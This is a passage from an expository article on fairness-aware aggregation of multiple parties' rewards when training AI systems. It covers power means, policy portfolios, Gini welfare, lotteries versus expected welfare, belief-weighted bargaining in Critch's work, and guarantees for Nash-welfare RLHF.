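In one test, agents learned from 300 recorded runs of random movement through a grid of four rooms. The grid had three goals, each counted as a separate objective. An agent trained to maximise the sum favoured the nearest goal. Its total return was 0.086, and it scored 0.50 on Jain's index, which is 1 when all objectives do equally well. Training for Nash welfare raised the index to 0.996 and lowered the total by about 5%, to 0.082. On simulated robots with two objectives, FairDICE matched or exceeded the Nash welfare of rival methods, even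 after a search over 30 sets of weights for each rival.

The same paper shows with an example why a developer can't always keep the final weights and retrain. Suppose two actions are worth (1, 4) and (3, 1). Nash welfare is highest when the model takes the first action with probability 7/12, which gives returns of about (1.83, 2.75). With 1 divided by each return as its fixed weight, both actions score exactly 2, so every mixture ties. Adding the penalty for departing from the recordings breaks the tie, and the fixed weights then recover the right policy.

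*Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) also reduces the problem to a series of weighted sums, but starts from a target set of all utility vectors whose power mean is at least $c$. In each round, the method finds the point in this set closest to the current utilities and uses the direction towards it as the next weights. If all utilities at that point are positive, these weights are the marginal weights there. If no policy can reach the target set, the closest policy may not have the highest power mean.

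The practical version needs little extra training because it combines models already trained on single objectives. In tests on Llama-2-7B with $p = 0.5$ and seven rounds, equal weights on harmlessness and helpfulness gave a result 0.015 from the target, compared with 0.078 for rewarded soups and 0.103 for a method that combines the models' predictions using fixed weights. For harmlessness and humour, it was only slightly closer to the target than the fixed-we
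ight method (0.720 against 0.723).

They also tried maximising the minimum. For harmlessness and helpfulness, the lower of the two scores was 0.034 with their method, better than the −0.135 of MaxMin-RLHF. For harmlessness and humour, MaxMin-RLHF did slightly better, with 1.146 against 1.097. When two groups wanted different power means, a variant of MaxMin-RLHF came closer than their method to satisfying both in three of ten comparisons. Training directly on the power mean of the rewards did badly in most settings. The researchers suspect that replacing negative rewards with zero, which this approach required, left the model with no gradient to follow.

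### How much the choice of p matters

If the hospital must pick a single behaviour, A is best when $p$ is above about 0.77, B when $p$ is between about −4.7 and 0.77, and C when $p$ is lower. An engineer who favours $p = 0.5$ and an ethicist who favours $p = -4$ would therefore both choose B.

B also does fairly well outside its own range. At $p = 1$ it scores 5, which is 9% below A, and under the minimum it scores 4, which is 11% below C. These are its worst cases, so B is never more than about 11% below the best available score, while C can fall 18% below it and A 78%.

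If the chatbot can mix behaviours, and we average each group's utility before taking the power mean, the choice changes more gradually. The best policy is all A when the exponent is above about 0.88, a mixture of A and B down to 0.29, and all B down to −1.7. Below that, the share of C increases as the exponent falls, but the policy approaches all C only as the exponent goes to minus infinity.

Options with similar scores can have different outcomes for the parties. A and B tie near $p = 0.77$, where a tiny change in $p$ barely changes the best score but can switch the choice between them, so that group 1 loses 4 points and group 2 gains 3.

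The percentages also depend on the zero point. If the hospital added 90 to everyone's utilities, the behaviours would be worth (100, 91), (96, 94) and (94.5, 94.5). Even A would then never be more than 4% below the best score, although the patients would disagree as much as before.

### A few policies that cover every p

Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, propose giving decision-makers a short list of policies instead of asking them to choose $p$ in advance. Let $W_p(\pi)$ be a policy's power mean and let $c$ be a number between 0 and 1. A set of policies is a $c$-approximate portfolio if, for every $p$ from minus infinity to 1, it contains some policy $\pi$ with

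$$W_p(\pi) \;\ge\; c \cdot \max_{\pi'} W_p(\pi').$$

The paper writes α for $c$, but this α is unrelated to the one in α-fairness. By this definition, B alone is a portfolio for the hospital at $c = 0.85$ but not at $c = 0.9$.

The algorithm moves upwards from a low value of $p$. With $N$ parties it starts at

$$p_0 = -\frac{\ln N}{\ln(1/c)}.$$

For exponents at or below $p_0$, the power mean is at most $1/c$ times the minimum, so the best policy for $p_0$ is good enough for all of them. The algorithm then finds a higher exponent $b$ up to which this policy is still good enough, trains the best policy for $b$, and repeats until it has covered every exponent up to 1.

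The algorithm finds $b$ using the fact that power means rise with $p$. If a policy's score at $a$ is at least $c$ times the best possible score at $b$, the policy meets the target everywhere between them, because its own score there is no lower than at $a$ and the best possible score is no higher than at $b$. The search starts with the interval from the current $p$ to 1. If the interval fails this test, the algorithm finds the best possible score at the midpoint. It raises $a$ to the midpoint if the policy's score at $a$ is at least $\sqrt{c}$ times that best score, and otherwise lowers $b$ to the midpoint. Then it tests the new interval.

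For the hospital with $c = 0.9$, the search starts at $p_0 \approx -6.6$ and selects C. C passes the test up to $p \approx -0.9$, where the best behaviour is B. B passes from there to $p = 1$, so the portfolio contains C and B. It leaves out A because B still reaches 91% of A's score at $p = 1$.

The number of policies is at most proportional to $\ln \kappa / \ln(1/c)$, where $\kappa$ is the highest possible reward divided by the lowest. The best achievable score must rise by a factor of at least $1/\sqrt{c}$ for each new policy, except perhaps the last, and it can't rise by more than a factor of $\kappa$ in total. The bound doesn't depend on the number of parties, but it is loose. With $\kappa = 10$ and $c = 0.9$, the constants in the proof allow about 45 policies.

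Kim and colleagues tested the method on three problems. In the first, a simulated taxi divided its time among four routes. In the second, an agency distributed aid to 12 groups of neighbourhoods after a disaster. The third used data from ARMMAN, an Indian organisation that sends mothers weekly recorded health messages. Its health workers can phone only a limited number of women each week to encourage them to keep listening, and the policy determines which women they call.

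Each score below is a portfolio's worst result across the tested values of $p$, measured as a share of the best achievable score for that $p$. The comparison portfolios contained either the best policies for random values of $p$ or policies chosen at random. The last column shows how many times the main algorithm had to find the best policy for some $p$.

| Problem | Policies | Portfolio algorithm | Random values of $p$ | Random policies | Optimisations |
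|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster aid | 1 | 0.706 | 0.647 | 0.534 | 2 |
| Disaster aid | 2 | 0.904 | 0.890 | 0.568 | 9 |
| Disaster aid | 4 | 0.998 | 0.888 | 0.609 | 43 |
| Health calls | 1 | 0.924 | 0.716 | 0.479 | 2 |
| Health calls | 3 | 0.982 | 0.929 | 0.589 | 15 |
| Health calls | 7 | 1.000 | 0.953 | 0.667 | 69 |
| Taxi | 3 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 44 |
| Taxi | 8 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 118 |
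| Taxi | 10 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.60 | 144 |

No portfolio needed more than ten policies. The taxi's eight-policy portfolio missed its target of 0.9, probably because reinforcement learning is noisy and doesn't reliably find the best policy for a given $p$.

Needing 69 or 144 optimisations would be a serious problem for language models if each one were a training run. In these experiments, the researchers mostly had to pick the best of a fixed list of trained policies. They also offer a method that needs fewer optimisations, one for each policy in the portfolio. It starts with a very low $p$ and with $p = 1$, then keeps adding the midpoint of whichever interval seems worst covered. It reached 0.990 with seven health policies and 0.92 with ten taxi policies.

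The health data covered 2,100 women over 12 weeks. A woman counted as engaged in a week if she listened for more than 30 seconds. The researchers trained 200 policies on reward functions that prioritized different social groups. One portfolio, built with a target of only $c = 0.6$, contained three policies, and the researchers charted how each one served women of different ages and education levels.

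A single policy reached 92% of the best score for every $p$, but the three policies benefited different age and education groups. Staff and patients are likely to care about such differences, but staff who looked only at the scores might have seen no reason for further discussion.

### Portfolios and the Pareto frontier

A full Pareto frontier contains every efficient trade-off, without assuming anything about how to weigh the parties. Kim and colleagues object that it is usually too large to compute and gives decision-makers no guidance on how to choose. Each policy in a portfolio is the best for at least one value of $p$, so people can connect that policy to a view about fairness, though they still have to decide which view they hold.

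A portfolio is smaller partly because it leaves out options that some people might want. Suppose the hospital adds a behaviour worth (10.5, 0.2). It is Pareto-optimal, since nothing else gives group 1 as much. But A has a higher total and a higher minimum, and no power mean with $p \le 1$ ranks the new behaviour above A. Someone who thinks group 1 should count for much more would find this behaviour on the frontier but not in the portfolio, because equal weighting of the parties is built into the method before anyone sees the list.

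A portfolio can cover unequal weights instead of different values of $p$. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models with PALM, an algorithm that builds a set of models containing a near-optimal one for every weighted sum of the rewards. PALM lays out a grid of weights, trains a model only where the existing ones might not be good enough, then removes redundant models. With two safety-related rewards, it needed 8 optimisations for a grid of 25 weights and kept 4 models. With four rewards, it needed 11 or 12 for a grid of 14,911 and kept 5. However, the bound on the portfolio's size grows exponentially with the number of rewards, whereas a portfolio over $p$ has only one parameter to cover.

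One of the paper's examples shows why it helps to look at models before choosing weights. For a prompt about whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun, equal weights on the two rewards gave almost the same answer as putting all the weight on one of them. The weights PALM chose, about 0.70 and 0.30, gave an answer noticeably different from both extremes.

### Weighting parties by rank

Generalised Gini welfare is another way to move from the average towards leximin. It sorts the utilities from lowest to highest, $u_{(1)} \le \dots \le u_{(M)}$, and gives larger weights to lower positions:

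$$G(u) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \omega_i\, u_{(i)}, \qquad \omega_1 > \omega_2 > \dots > \omega_M > 0, \quad \sum_i \omega_i = 1.$$

Equal weights give the average, and putting all the weight on the lowest position gives the minimum. In the hospital example, let ω be the weight on whichever group is worse off. A is best when ω is between 1/2 and 4/7, B when it is between 4/7 and 3/4, and C when it is above 3/4.

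Gini welfare ranks any two given outcomes the same way as leximin if each weight is small enough relative to the one before it. For example, leximin ranks (3.01, 3.01, 3.01) above (3, 8, 8), and Gini welfare agrees once each weight is less than about 0.2% of the previous one. Power means also agree with leximin on any two given outcomes when $p$ is low enough, but for this pair $p$ must be below about −330.

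Adding the same constant to everyone's utilities doesn't change a Gini ranking, so this method works with negative rewards and needs no absolute zero, though it still needs utilities that are comparable between parties. It also violates separability. Suppose the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, from worst-off to best-off, and two parties can have either (2, 8) or (3, 5.5). If a third party has 1 either way, the second option ranks higher. If the third party has 10 either way, the first ranks higher. This is a fault if we think the importance of a gap between two people shouldn't depend on how well others are doing.

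In *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Siddique, Li and Cao (2026) use this function to train one network that can follow many different preference weights. They argue that any policy that maximises it also maximises some ordinary weighted sum, so a search over weighted sums won't miss it. As with other Pareto-optimal policies, this holds only if the feasible set is convex. If the options are (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), with no lotteries, Gini welfare selects (4, 4) whenever ω is above 0.6, but no weighted sum does.

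### Who chooses p

The main objection to all these formulas is that a parameter can hide a moral decision. Changing $p$ from 1 to −1 quadruples the relative weight of a party that has half as much as another, but an engineer might treat $p$ like a learning rate and adjust it to improve a benchmark score without consulting anyone.

Defenders can reply, as they can for Harsanyi's weights, that a developer who simply adds up rewards has also chosen a $p$, namely 1, and that writing it down lets other people argue about it. A value of $p$ also implies an exchange rate that non-specialists can judge. At $p = -1$, for instance, a small gain for someone with 3 points justifies a loss up to four times as large for someone with 6.

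This reply works only if the developer also publishes the zero point and the units. Adding 90 to both utilities would reduce that ratio from 4 to about 1.07. Publishing the exchange rates at the utilities the model produces would be more informative than publishing the value of $p$ alone.

Xiong and Singh suggest that future work could learn $p$ from people's preferences. The engineer would then no longer choose $p$, but someone would still have to choose whose preferences to use and how to combine them if people disagreed about $p$.

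## Lotteries and repeated decisions

When a policy involves chance, a developer can average each party's utility over the possible outcomes and then apply a welfare function, as most of the examples so far have done. She can also apply the welfare function to each outcome and average the results. If $u$ is the utility vector of a single outcome and $W$ is the welfare function, the two calculations are

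$$W\big(\mathbb{E}[u]\big) \;\;\text{(welfare of expected utilities)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[W(u)\big] \;\;\text{(expected welfare)}.$$

In reinforcement learning, these are called scalarised expected returns and expected scalarised returns, as Kim and colleagues note. Their portfolio method works with either.

The order doesn't matter for the sum, but it can reverse the choice under other rules. Suppose the options are worth (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4).

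| Calculation | Coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (0.4, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Product of expected utilities | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Minimum of expected utilities | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Expected product | 0 | 0.16 |
| Expected minimum | 0 | 0.4 |

Nash welfare and maximin both choose the coin toss if we average each party's utility over the possible results before applying the rule, because the toss is worth (0.5, 0.5) in expectation. If we instead apply the rule to each result and then average the scores, both choose the compromise, because each result of the toss leaves one party with nothing.

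Both orders have a drawback. Applying the welfare function to expected utilities rates the toss as perfectly equal, although its outcome is always unequal. Taking the expected value of welfare selects the compromise, although both parties have higher expected utility under the toss, so it violates the Pareto principle for lotteries.

Expected welfare also depends on how the developer writes the formula. The product and the geometric mean always rank single outcomes the same way, but they can rank lotteries differently. For example, an even chance of (0.9, 0.9) or (0.05, 0.05) has a higher expected product than a certain (0.5, 0.5), 0.41 against 0.25, but a lower expected geometric mean, 0.475 against 0.5. A developer who maximizes the expected product would therefore choose the gamble, even though it is worse in expectation for both parties.

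### One conversation or a thousand

According to Kim and colleagues, expected welfare generally suits a policy that will run once, and the welfare of expected utilities suits one that will run many times while rewards accumulate.

For example, two siblings might ask a chatbot to draw up a care plan for their mother, with the three options above. If they ask only once, a coin toss leaves one of them with nothing. If they ask 1,000 similar questions and the chatbot tosses a coin each time, each sibling ends up with about 500 points, give or take 16, compared with 400 from the compromise, so the order of averaging hardly matters. Even with 16 questions, the sibling who does worse can expect slightly more than the compromise's 0.4 points per question. A chatbot that remembers earlier answers can alternate between the siblings' preferred options, which gives each of them exactly 0.5 points per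 question after any even number of questions.

Repetition helps only if the same parties come back. If 1,000 different pairs of siblings ask one question each, the coin tosses leave 1,000 people with nothing, even though older and younger siblings do equally well on average. The hospital has the same problem. If its chatbot follows A half the time and B half the time, group 2 gets an average of 2.5, but a patient in that group who asks one question gets either 1 or 4. A developer who averages before applying a rule has to decide whether to count each group or each patient as a party.

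Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, argue for optimising the welfare of expected returns, on the grounds that optimising expected welfare can't guarantee fair treatment when the welfare function is non-linear. This is a good argument if fairness means equal expected returns, but it won't persuade somebody who cares how a single run ends, because tossing a coin to decide which of two people gets everything also gives them equal expected returns.

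They also explain that standard reinforcement learning struggles with such objectives because it maximises the sum of the rewards from each step, and the welfare of a whole run isn't the sum of the welfare of its steps. If the first sibling has just won a point, raising the final minimum means favouring the second sibling next, so the best action depends on the rewards so far. Their method therefore gives the running totals of these rewards to the network that adjusts the policy.

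Only expected welfare requires this memory. A randomised policy that depends only on the current situation and the time step can reproduce any feasible set of action frequencies, so it can maximise the welfare of expected returns without memory.

### Preferring a lottery to each of its outcomes

A planner who averages each party's utility before applying Nash welfare or leximin ranks a coin toss between (1, 0) and (0, 1) above either outcome, although the toss always produces one of them. This violates expected-utility theory, which values a lottery at the average value of its outcomes, and that average can't exceed the value of the best outcome.

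The axiom responsible is independence, which is also the source of the coin-toss objection that *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (Diamond, 1967) raises against Harsanyi's theorem. Suppose a planner is indifferent between giving an indivisible good to one person and giving it to another. Now replace each option with a lottery that has a one-half chance of that option and a one-half chance of giving the good to the first person. The first lottery gives the first person the good for certain, while the second is a fair coin toss between the two people. Independence requires the planner to be indifferent between the two lotteries, although only the coin toss gives the second person a "fair shake".

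One reply to Diamond is that such a planner would keep tossing. Peter Hammond developed this reply in 1983 by requiring decisions to depend only on what can still happen. Diamond's supporters can answer that the planner remembers the first toss and knows that both people have had their chance. But then her choice depends on something that could have happened and didn't, which Hammond's requirement forbids.

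A planner can give up independence and still have a well-behaved rule. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, changed Harsanyi's axioms to allow a concern for fair chances, and derived a welfare function that is quadratic in the parties' utilities. Nash welfare, the product of the parties' expected gains, is quadratic only when there are two parties, so their result doesn't support it in general.

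Garrabrant also rejects independence for groups. In his example, a married couple, Alice and Bob, must choose a city to live in. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston, and they would choose Boston because Bob cares more. Then Bob learns that he has an 80% chance of getting a wonderful job in California, which Alice likes about as much as Boston. They decide to move to California if he gets the job and to Atlanta if he doesn't. Bob already does very well in most possible futures, so it seems fair for Alice to have her way in the rest.

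We can reproduce this pattern with invented utilities of (3, 1) for Atlanta, (2, 4) for Boston and (2, 10) for California, where Alice's utility comes first. Nash welfare selects Boston over Atlanta, with a product of 8 against 3. With the possible job, the plan that falls back on Boston has expected utilities of (2, 8.8), and the one that falls back on Atlanta has (2.2, 8.2). The products are 17.6 and about 18.0, so Atlanta is now the better fallback. Mixing both cities with the same chance of California has reversed their order, which violates independence.

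The usual objection is that somebody could exploit the couple. If the job falls through and they compare the cities afresh, they prefer Boston and would pay a small fee to switch, although they could have planned on Boston for free. Garrabrant replies that they would keep to the plan they made before they knew whether Bob would get the job. This protects them from exploitation, but it is hard on Bob, who must live in Atlanta because of a job he never got.

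Commenters on Garrabrant's argument offered several replies:

- **The rule is a procedure, not a preference.** A couple can have good reasons to use a decision procedure that breaks the axioms, just as a committee can, but this doesn't show that a rational agent may have such preferences. Garrabrant asked in return why Bob can have preferences and the couple can't.
- **Compensation would be better.** Bob could promise to make it up to Alice if they moved to Boston, which might leave both of them better off. Garrabrant agreed that this works when people can transfer utility freely at a known rate, but he assumed that the couple can't do so for such a large decision.
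- **The outcomes are incomplete.** If Atlanta after a failed job application counts as a different outcome from Atlanta with no application, the couple can satisfy independence. The cost is that expected-utility theory rules out much less once outcomes can include their own history.

A developer needs only a procedure for choosing a policy, so she doesn't have to settle whether a group can have preferences. Training then fixes the model's behaviour. The couple's problem returns if she applies the rule again partway through. For instance, if she retrains the chatbot every month and counts only future utilities, a party that gave way last month in return for a better deal this month may never get it. She can avoid this by counting each party's past gains as well as its expected future gains.

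Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise a different worry about averaging first. In their example, James has a fixed sum to give away and is unsure whether relieving poverty or helping animals does more good. Many people in his position want to divide the money. Nash welfare can recommend dividing it even if each moral theory values every dollar equally, but it is then indifferent between doing so and tossing a suitably weighted coin to decide which cause gets all of it. They doubt that people who want to divide their donations would be just as happy to toss a coin.

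They consider the defence that if everyone in James's position tossed a coin, donations as a whole would almost certainly be split. They reject it because it applies a theory of individual decision-making to a problem of coordination between many people. The defence seems stronger for a widely used chatbot, because a single policy governs all of its conversations.

### How much to settle in one bargain

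Repeated decisions also allow parties to trade across issues. Suppose a chatbot receives two prompts equally often, and each of two parties cares a lot about one prompt and little about the other. On prompt 1 the possible responses are worth (10, 0) and (0, 1) to the two parties, and on prompt 2 they are worth (1, 0) and (0, 10).

If the developer makes a separate Nash bargain for each prompt, with zero as the disagreement point, the proportional-lottery result for two opposed options implies that each bargain is a coin toss. The parties then expect (5, 0.5) from prompt 1 and (0.5, 5) from prompt 2, for a total of (5.5, 5.5). In one joint bargain over both prompts, party 1 gets its way on prompt 1 and party 2 on prompt 2, for a total of (10, 10).

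| The developer applies the rule to | Sum | Nash welfare | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each response | (10, 10) | Every response scores 0 | Every response scores 0 |
| Each prompt, after averaging over responses | (10, 10) | (5.5, 5.5) | (1.8, 1.8) |
| Both prompts together | (10, 10) | (10, 10) | (10, 10) |

Separate bargains reduce the parties' payoffs most under maximin. On prompt 1, maximin would select the response worth 10 to party 1 only one time in eleven, so that the parties get an expected value of 0.91 each.

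The top row matters because it describes a natural way to train a model. If a developer combines several reward models into one welfare score for each response and trains on the average score, she is using expected welfare. In this example, neither the product nor the minimum would give the model any training signal. Leximin would happen to favor the right response to both prompts, because it breaks ties using the better-off party's welfare.

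The sum reaches (10, 10) at every level because adding up totals gives the same result in any order. But it needs a common unit for the parties' gains. The joint Nash bargain doesn't, because it finds the trade by comparing each party's gain on one prompt with that party's gain on the other.

The example has the same structure as Jenny's two decisions, described earlier. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the general difficulty a problem of small worlds. Nobody can treat all their decisions as one, so a usable theory has to give roughly the same advice under many different smaller-scale descriptions of those decisions. Nash bargaining violates this requirement, which they call small-world consistency.

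A developer can partly solve this problem by estimating averages over many prompts. At the joint Nash solution, each party's implied weight is 1 divided by its average gain, and the same weights apply to every prompt. She can therefore keep running estimates of the average gains and use them to score individual responses with a weighted sum. In this example, both parties gain equally, so the weights are equal and the weighted sum picks the right response on each prompt. If two responses tie under the weights, she still needs the averages to decide how often to use each.

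When the averages aren't available, comparing stakes can help. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, defend dividing donations between charities in proportion to one's credence in the theories that recommend them. But they suggest that in a sequence of choices, each choice should give priority to the theories that regard it as higher stakes than the other choices. In the example with two prompts, this gives (10, 10). It requires comparing stakes only within each theory, but also some idea of which choices are still to come.

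A wider bargain can leave some people worse off. Party 2 gets nothing on prompt 1, and its gain on prompt 2 makes up for this only if the same people benefit. If the members of party 2 who send prompt 1 never send prompt 2, they lose from a trade that benefits other people.

The terms also depend on how often each prompt arrives. If prompt 1 arrives nine times as often as prompt 2, the joint bargain gives the parties totals of 90 and 10 over ten prompts, compared with 45.5 and 9.5 from separate bargains. Party 1 now receives nearly all the benefit of bargaining jointly. If the developer misjudges how common the prompts are, she may agree to terms that one party would have rejected.

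### When the parties expect different things

Harsanyi's theorem fails when parties disagree about probabilities, because each would rather bet on its own forecast. Over many decisions, these bets lead an efficient policy to give more weight to the values of whichever party's forecasts prove more accurate.

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) studied two players who jointly own a machine that acts for them over many steps. Each player has a utility function and a probabilistic model of how the world works and what the machine will observe. The players know each other's beliefs and still disagree. A policy is efficient if no other policy is better for both players, each judging by their own beliefs.

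The result is that a policy is efficient only if, for some starting weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, it always chooses the action that maximises

$$w_1\,P_1(o \mid a)\;\mathbb{E}_1[U_1 \mid o, a] \;+\; w_2\,P_2(o \mid a)\;\mathbb{E}_2[U_2 \mid o, a].$$

Here $o$ and $a$ are the observations and actions so far, and $P_j(o \mid a)$ is the probability that player $j$'s model gave to those observations. Each player's beliefs determine both how good an action looks for that player and how much that player counts, because the player who predicted the observations better gains weight.

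The proof uses the weights from the separating-hyperplane argument. If the machine can randomise at the start, the set of expected utilities is convex, so an efficient policy maximises $w_1\mathbb{E}_1[U_1] + w_2\mathbb{E}_2[U_2]$. Each expectation is a sum over possible histories, weighted by that player's probabilities. The machine can choose its action separately after each history, so at that point it maximises a sum in which each player's weight is multiplied by the probability that player gave the history. This multiplication has the same form as Bayesian updating. If the players have the same beliefs, the probabilities cancel and the weights stay fixed, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

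In Critch's example, a robot must divide a cake between its two owners. The whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, half is worth 20, and none is worth 0. The first owner is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's camera, and the second is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to the first owner when it looks red and to the second when it looks green, each owner expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, which is more than the 20 they would get from half the cake.

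With equal starting weights, seeing red changes the weights to 0.9 and 0.1. Giving everything to the first owner then scores 27, compared with 20 for sharing and 3 for giving everything to the second. A robot with fixed weights shares the cake if the first owner's weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, and otherwise gives everything to the same owner whatever it sees. Critch proves that every policy with fixed weights is strictly worse than the bet for at least one owner.

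The shift also occurs under rules other than weighted sums. Nash welfare, leximin and, for two parties, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution all select efficient outcomes, so they also settle bets if a developer applies them to expected utilities based on each party's own beliefs. In the cake example, the product of expected utilities is 729 for the bet and 400 for sharing, so Nash welfare ranks the bet higher.

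Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a small agent that works this way. It moved around a grid representing a frozen lake on behalf of two principals, the paper's term for the people the agent serves. One wanted it to reach goal 1 and believed that every move would succeed. The other wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that each move had a 20% chance of slipping sideways.

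In a world where moves always succeeded, the agent first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves. The second principal had given those eight successes a probability of $0.8^8$, about 17%, so that principal's relative weight had fallen to about a sixth of its starting value. In a slippery world, the agent's first move slipped. The first principal had considered this impossible, so that principal's weight fell permanently to zero.

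Desai and colleagues also estimated how much reward the losing principal still expected, because a losing principal may want to end the cooperation. They ran 100 simulations from each position along the way. The second principal's expected reward stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. The first principal's expected reward collapsed at the first slip. As with Garrabrant's couple, the arrangement depends on holding the loser to a plan that looked good in advance. The experiment confirms that the agent settles bets, but it doesn't test whether people would accept the result.

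The main moral objection is that the rule does not treat people equally. Suppose the hospital's group 1 thinks that 1% of the chatbot's answers contain a serious error, and group 2 thinks that 5% do. If one of the first 100 answers contains such an error, group 1's weight relative to group 2's grows about twelvefold. If group 1 starts with a weight of 0.35, the chatbot would begin with B. Group 1's weight would then rise to about 0.86, and the chatbot would switch to A. Group 2 was wrong about the error rate, but that hardly seems a reason to give its wishes less weight.

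In an interview with Filan (2020), Critch said he didn't regard the result as a recommendation. He was interested in efficiency because parties are more likely to cooperate if each expects to do better than it would alone. He worried that failed cooperation over powerful AI could lead to conflict. But he accepted that cooperation on these terms is unfair to people who join with mistaken beliefs, since they lose a little influence with every wrong prediction. He suggested that fairness could be an added constraint, though he didn't know how to balance it with efficiency.

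Filan pointed out that institutions such as the stock market already reward people who predict well, and seem stable. Critch replied that the stock market has faced revolts too, and that it concentrates resources in institutions that can afford the best predictions. This is a worry for AI systems that would serve ordinary users alongside governments or large companies, because the better-informed party would keep gaining weight in the system's decisions for as long as it ran.

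The bet may not even be an improvement, because the owners can't both be right about the camera. Whatever the true probability of red, the bet produces a total of 30 and sharing produces 40. Mongin and Pivato (2018) describe the general conflict between respecting people's shared preferences before the uncertainty is resolved and respecting their preferences over final outcomes while applying a principle of rational choice for society. A planner can do both when everyone accepts the same probabilities, but not when people's probabilities differ.

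Sharing information before the bargain would remove some of this conflict. If the owners compared their evidence and agreed on a 50% chance of red, each would expect only 15 from the bet and prefer to share the cake. The bet appeals to both only if each is more than two-thirds sure of being right. Critch told Filan that he would like to see mechanisms that help the people and institutions governing an AI system share what they know. He suggests in his paper that one party might give up some weight in return for the other's information.

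## What happened when models were trained on these rules

Developers who train a model on a welfare function usually collect comparisons with a record of who made each one, fit a reward model for each party, choose a formula that combines the rewards, and train one policy to score well on the result. The hospital would need one reward model for group 1, another for group 2, and a single chatbot trained on, say, the product of the two groups' gains.

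The first step requires more than anonymous labels. Developers can sometimes recover the groups from patterns in the comparisons, and Halpern and colleagues add that an annotator's response time may show how strongly they feel. But small groups supply few comparisons, so their learned rewards are the least reliable. Reinforcement learning then searches for responses with high estimated rewards, some of which are overestimates.

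### Allowing for errors in the learned rewards

Zhong and colleagues designed a method for dealing with these mistakes. It assumes $M$ parties who each supply $n$ comparisons.

1. Fit all the rewards together. A pretrained model turns each prompt and response into a list of $d$ numerical features, and party $m$ gives them the weights $\theta_m$. The method assumes that $\theta_m = U\alpha_m$, where the matrix $U$ is the same for everyone and $\alpha_m$ contains only $r$ numbers, far fewer than $d$. For example, all patients might judge answers by their detail and their caution, and differ only in how much each matters to them, so $r$ would be 2. The developer finds the $U$ and $\alpha_m$ that make the recorded choices most probable under the Bradley–Terry model.
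2. Draw a confidence set around each party's estimate $\hat\theta_m$. The set contains every $\theta$ whose distance from the estimate is at most some radius $\Gamma$. The distance gives more weight to features that the party's comparisons tested heavily, so the set is narrow in those directions and wide in the others.
3. Score each policy by the lowest Nash welfare that the confidence sets allow:
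$$\hat J(\pi) = \min_{\theta_1, \dots, \theta_M} \; \prod_{m=1}^{M} V_m(\pi; \theta_m)^{1/M}.$$
4. Select the policy with the highest score.

Each party has its own confidence set and all utilities are positive, so step 3 amounts to finding the lowest plausible utility for each party and taking the geometric mean. Suppose the hospital's annotators saw many examples of C and few of B. The estimates are (6, 4) for B and (4.5, 4.5) for C, but the lowest plausible values are (5, 3) for B and (4.2, 4.2) for C. The products of these lower values are 15 and about 17.6, so the method selects C. With more comparisons involving B, its range would narrow and B could win, but until then the method favours the kinds of response that annotators have already judged.

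Let $J$ be the true Nash welfare, written as a geometric mean, and let $\pi^*$ be the best deterministic policy. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; C^* \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(r^2 + \frac{d\,r^2 \log d}{M} + \log\frac{M}{\delta}\right)},$$

where $\lesssim$ hides a constant factor. The coefficient $C^*$ is large if the comparisons rarely tested the features of the responses that the best policy would give. Four times as many comparisons from each party would halve the bound. The middle term is the cost of learning $U$, which the parties share.

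For example, with 4,096 features, 5 shared concerns, 1,000 parties and $\delta = 0.05$, the bracket is about 890. It would be about 4,096 if each party were fitted separately, so sharing reduces the comparisons needed from each party by a factor of between four and five, ignoring constants. With only two parties, as in the hospital example, the middle term alone exceeds 4,096, so the bound shows no benefit from sharing. Zhong and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall much below $C^*\sqrt{r/n}$. With enough parties, their method comes within a factor of about $\sqrt{r}$ of that limit.

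The same bound holds if the developer replaces Nash welfare with the average or the minimum, so in this theory the amount of data needed is no reason to prefer one of the three rules.

A second guarantee is that the policy is approximately Pareto efficient, meaning that no other deterministic policy can raise one party's utility by more than a fraction $\tau$ without making another party worse off. But the bound on $\tau$ is $M$ times as large as the bound on welfare, where $M$ is the number of parties, because raising one party's utility by a small fraction $\tau$ raises the geometric mean by a fraction of only about $\tau/M$. With 1,000 parties, a policy could miss a large improvement for one of them and lose almost no Nash welfare.

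All of this depends on strong assumptions. The developer must know which party made each comparison. The parties must answer honestly, and they must have stable preferences and rewards that are linear in the known features. They must also differ enough to reveal all the shared concerns, and their comparisons must cover every direction in the feature space. The result holds only for a fixed reward constant, and changing that constant can change the best policy.

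Zhong and colleagues tested the method in simulations and did not train a language model. The first simulation had 3 prompts, 9 possible responses and 24 parties in three clusters with different preferences. Half of the parties in each cluster supplied $n$ comparisons and the other half supplied $2n$, with $n$ between 150 and 3,000. At every sample size, the method, which fits the parties jointly, had a smaller shortfall in Nash welfare than fitting each party separately. The theory does not guarantee this result, because with so few features the bound alone gives no reason to expect joint fitting to do better.

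Two baselines pooled the comparisons into one reward model, one counting every comparison equally and the other giving every party equal total weight. Both kept a large shortfall however much data they had, so rebalancing the data did not make up for losing the party labels. The policy trained for Nash welfare also beat the pooled model on both average and minimum utility. But the simulation did not include policies trained to maximize either of those, so it doesn't show which of the three rules works best.

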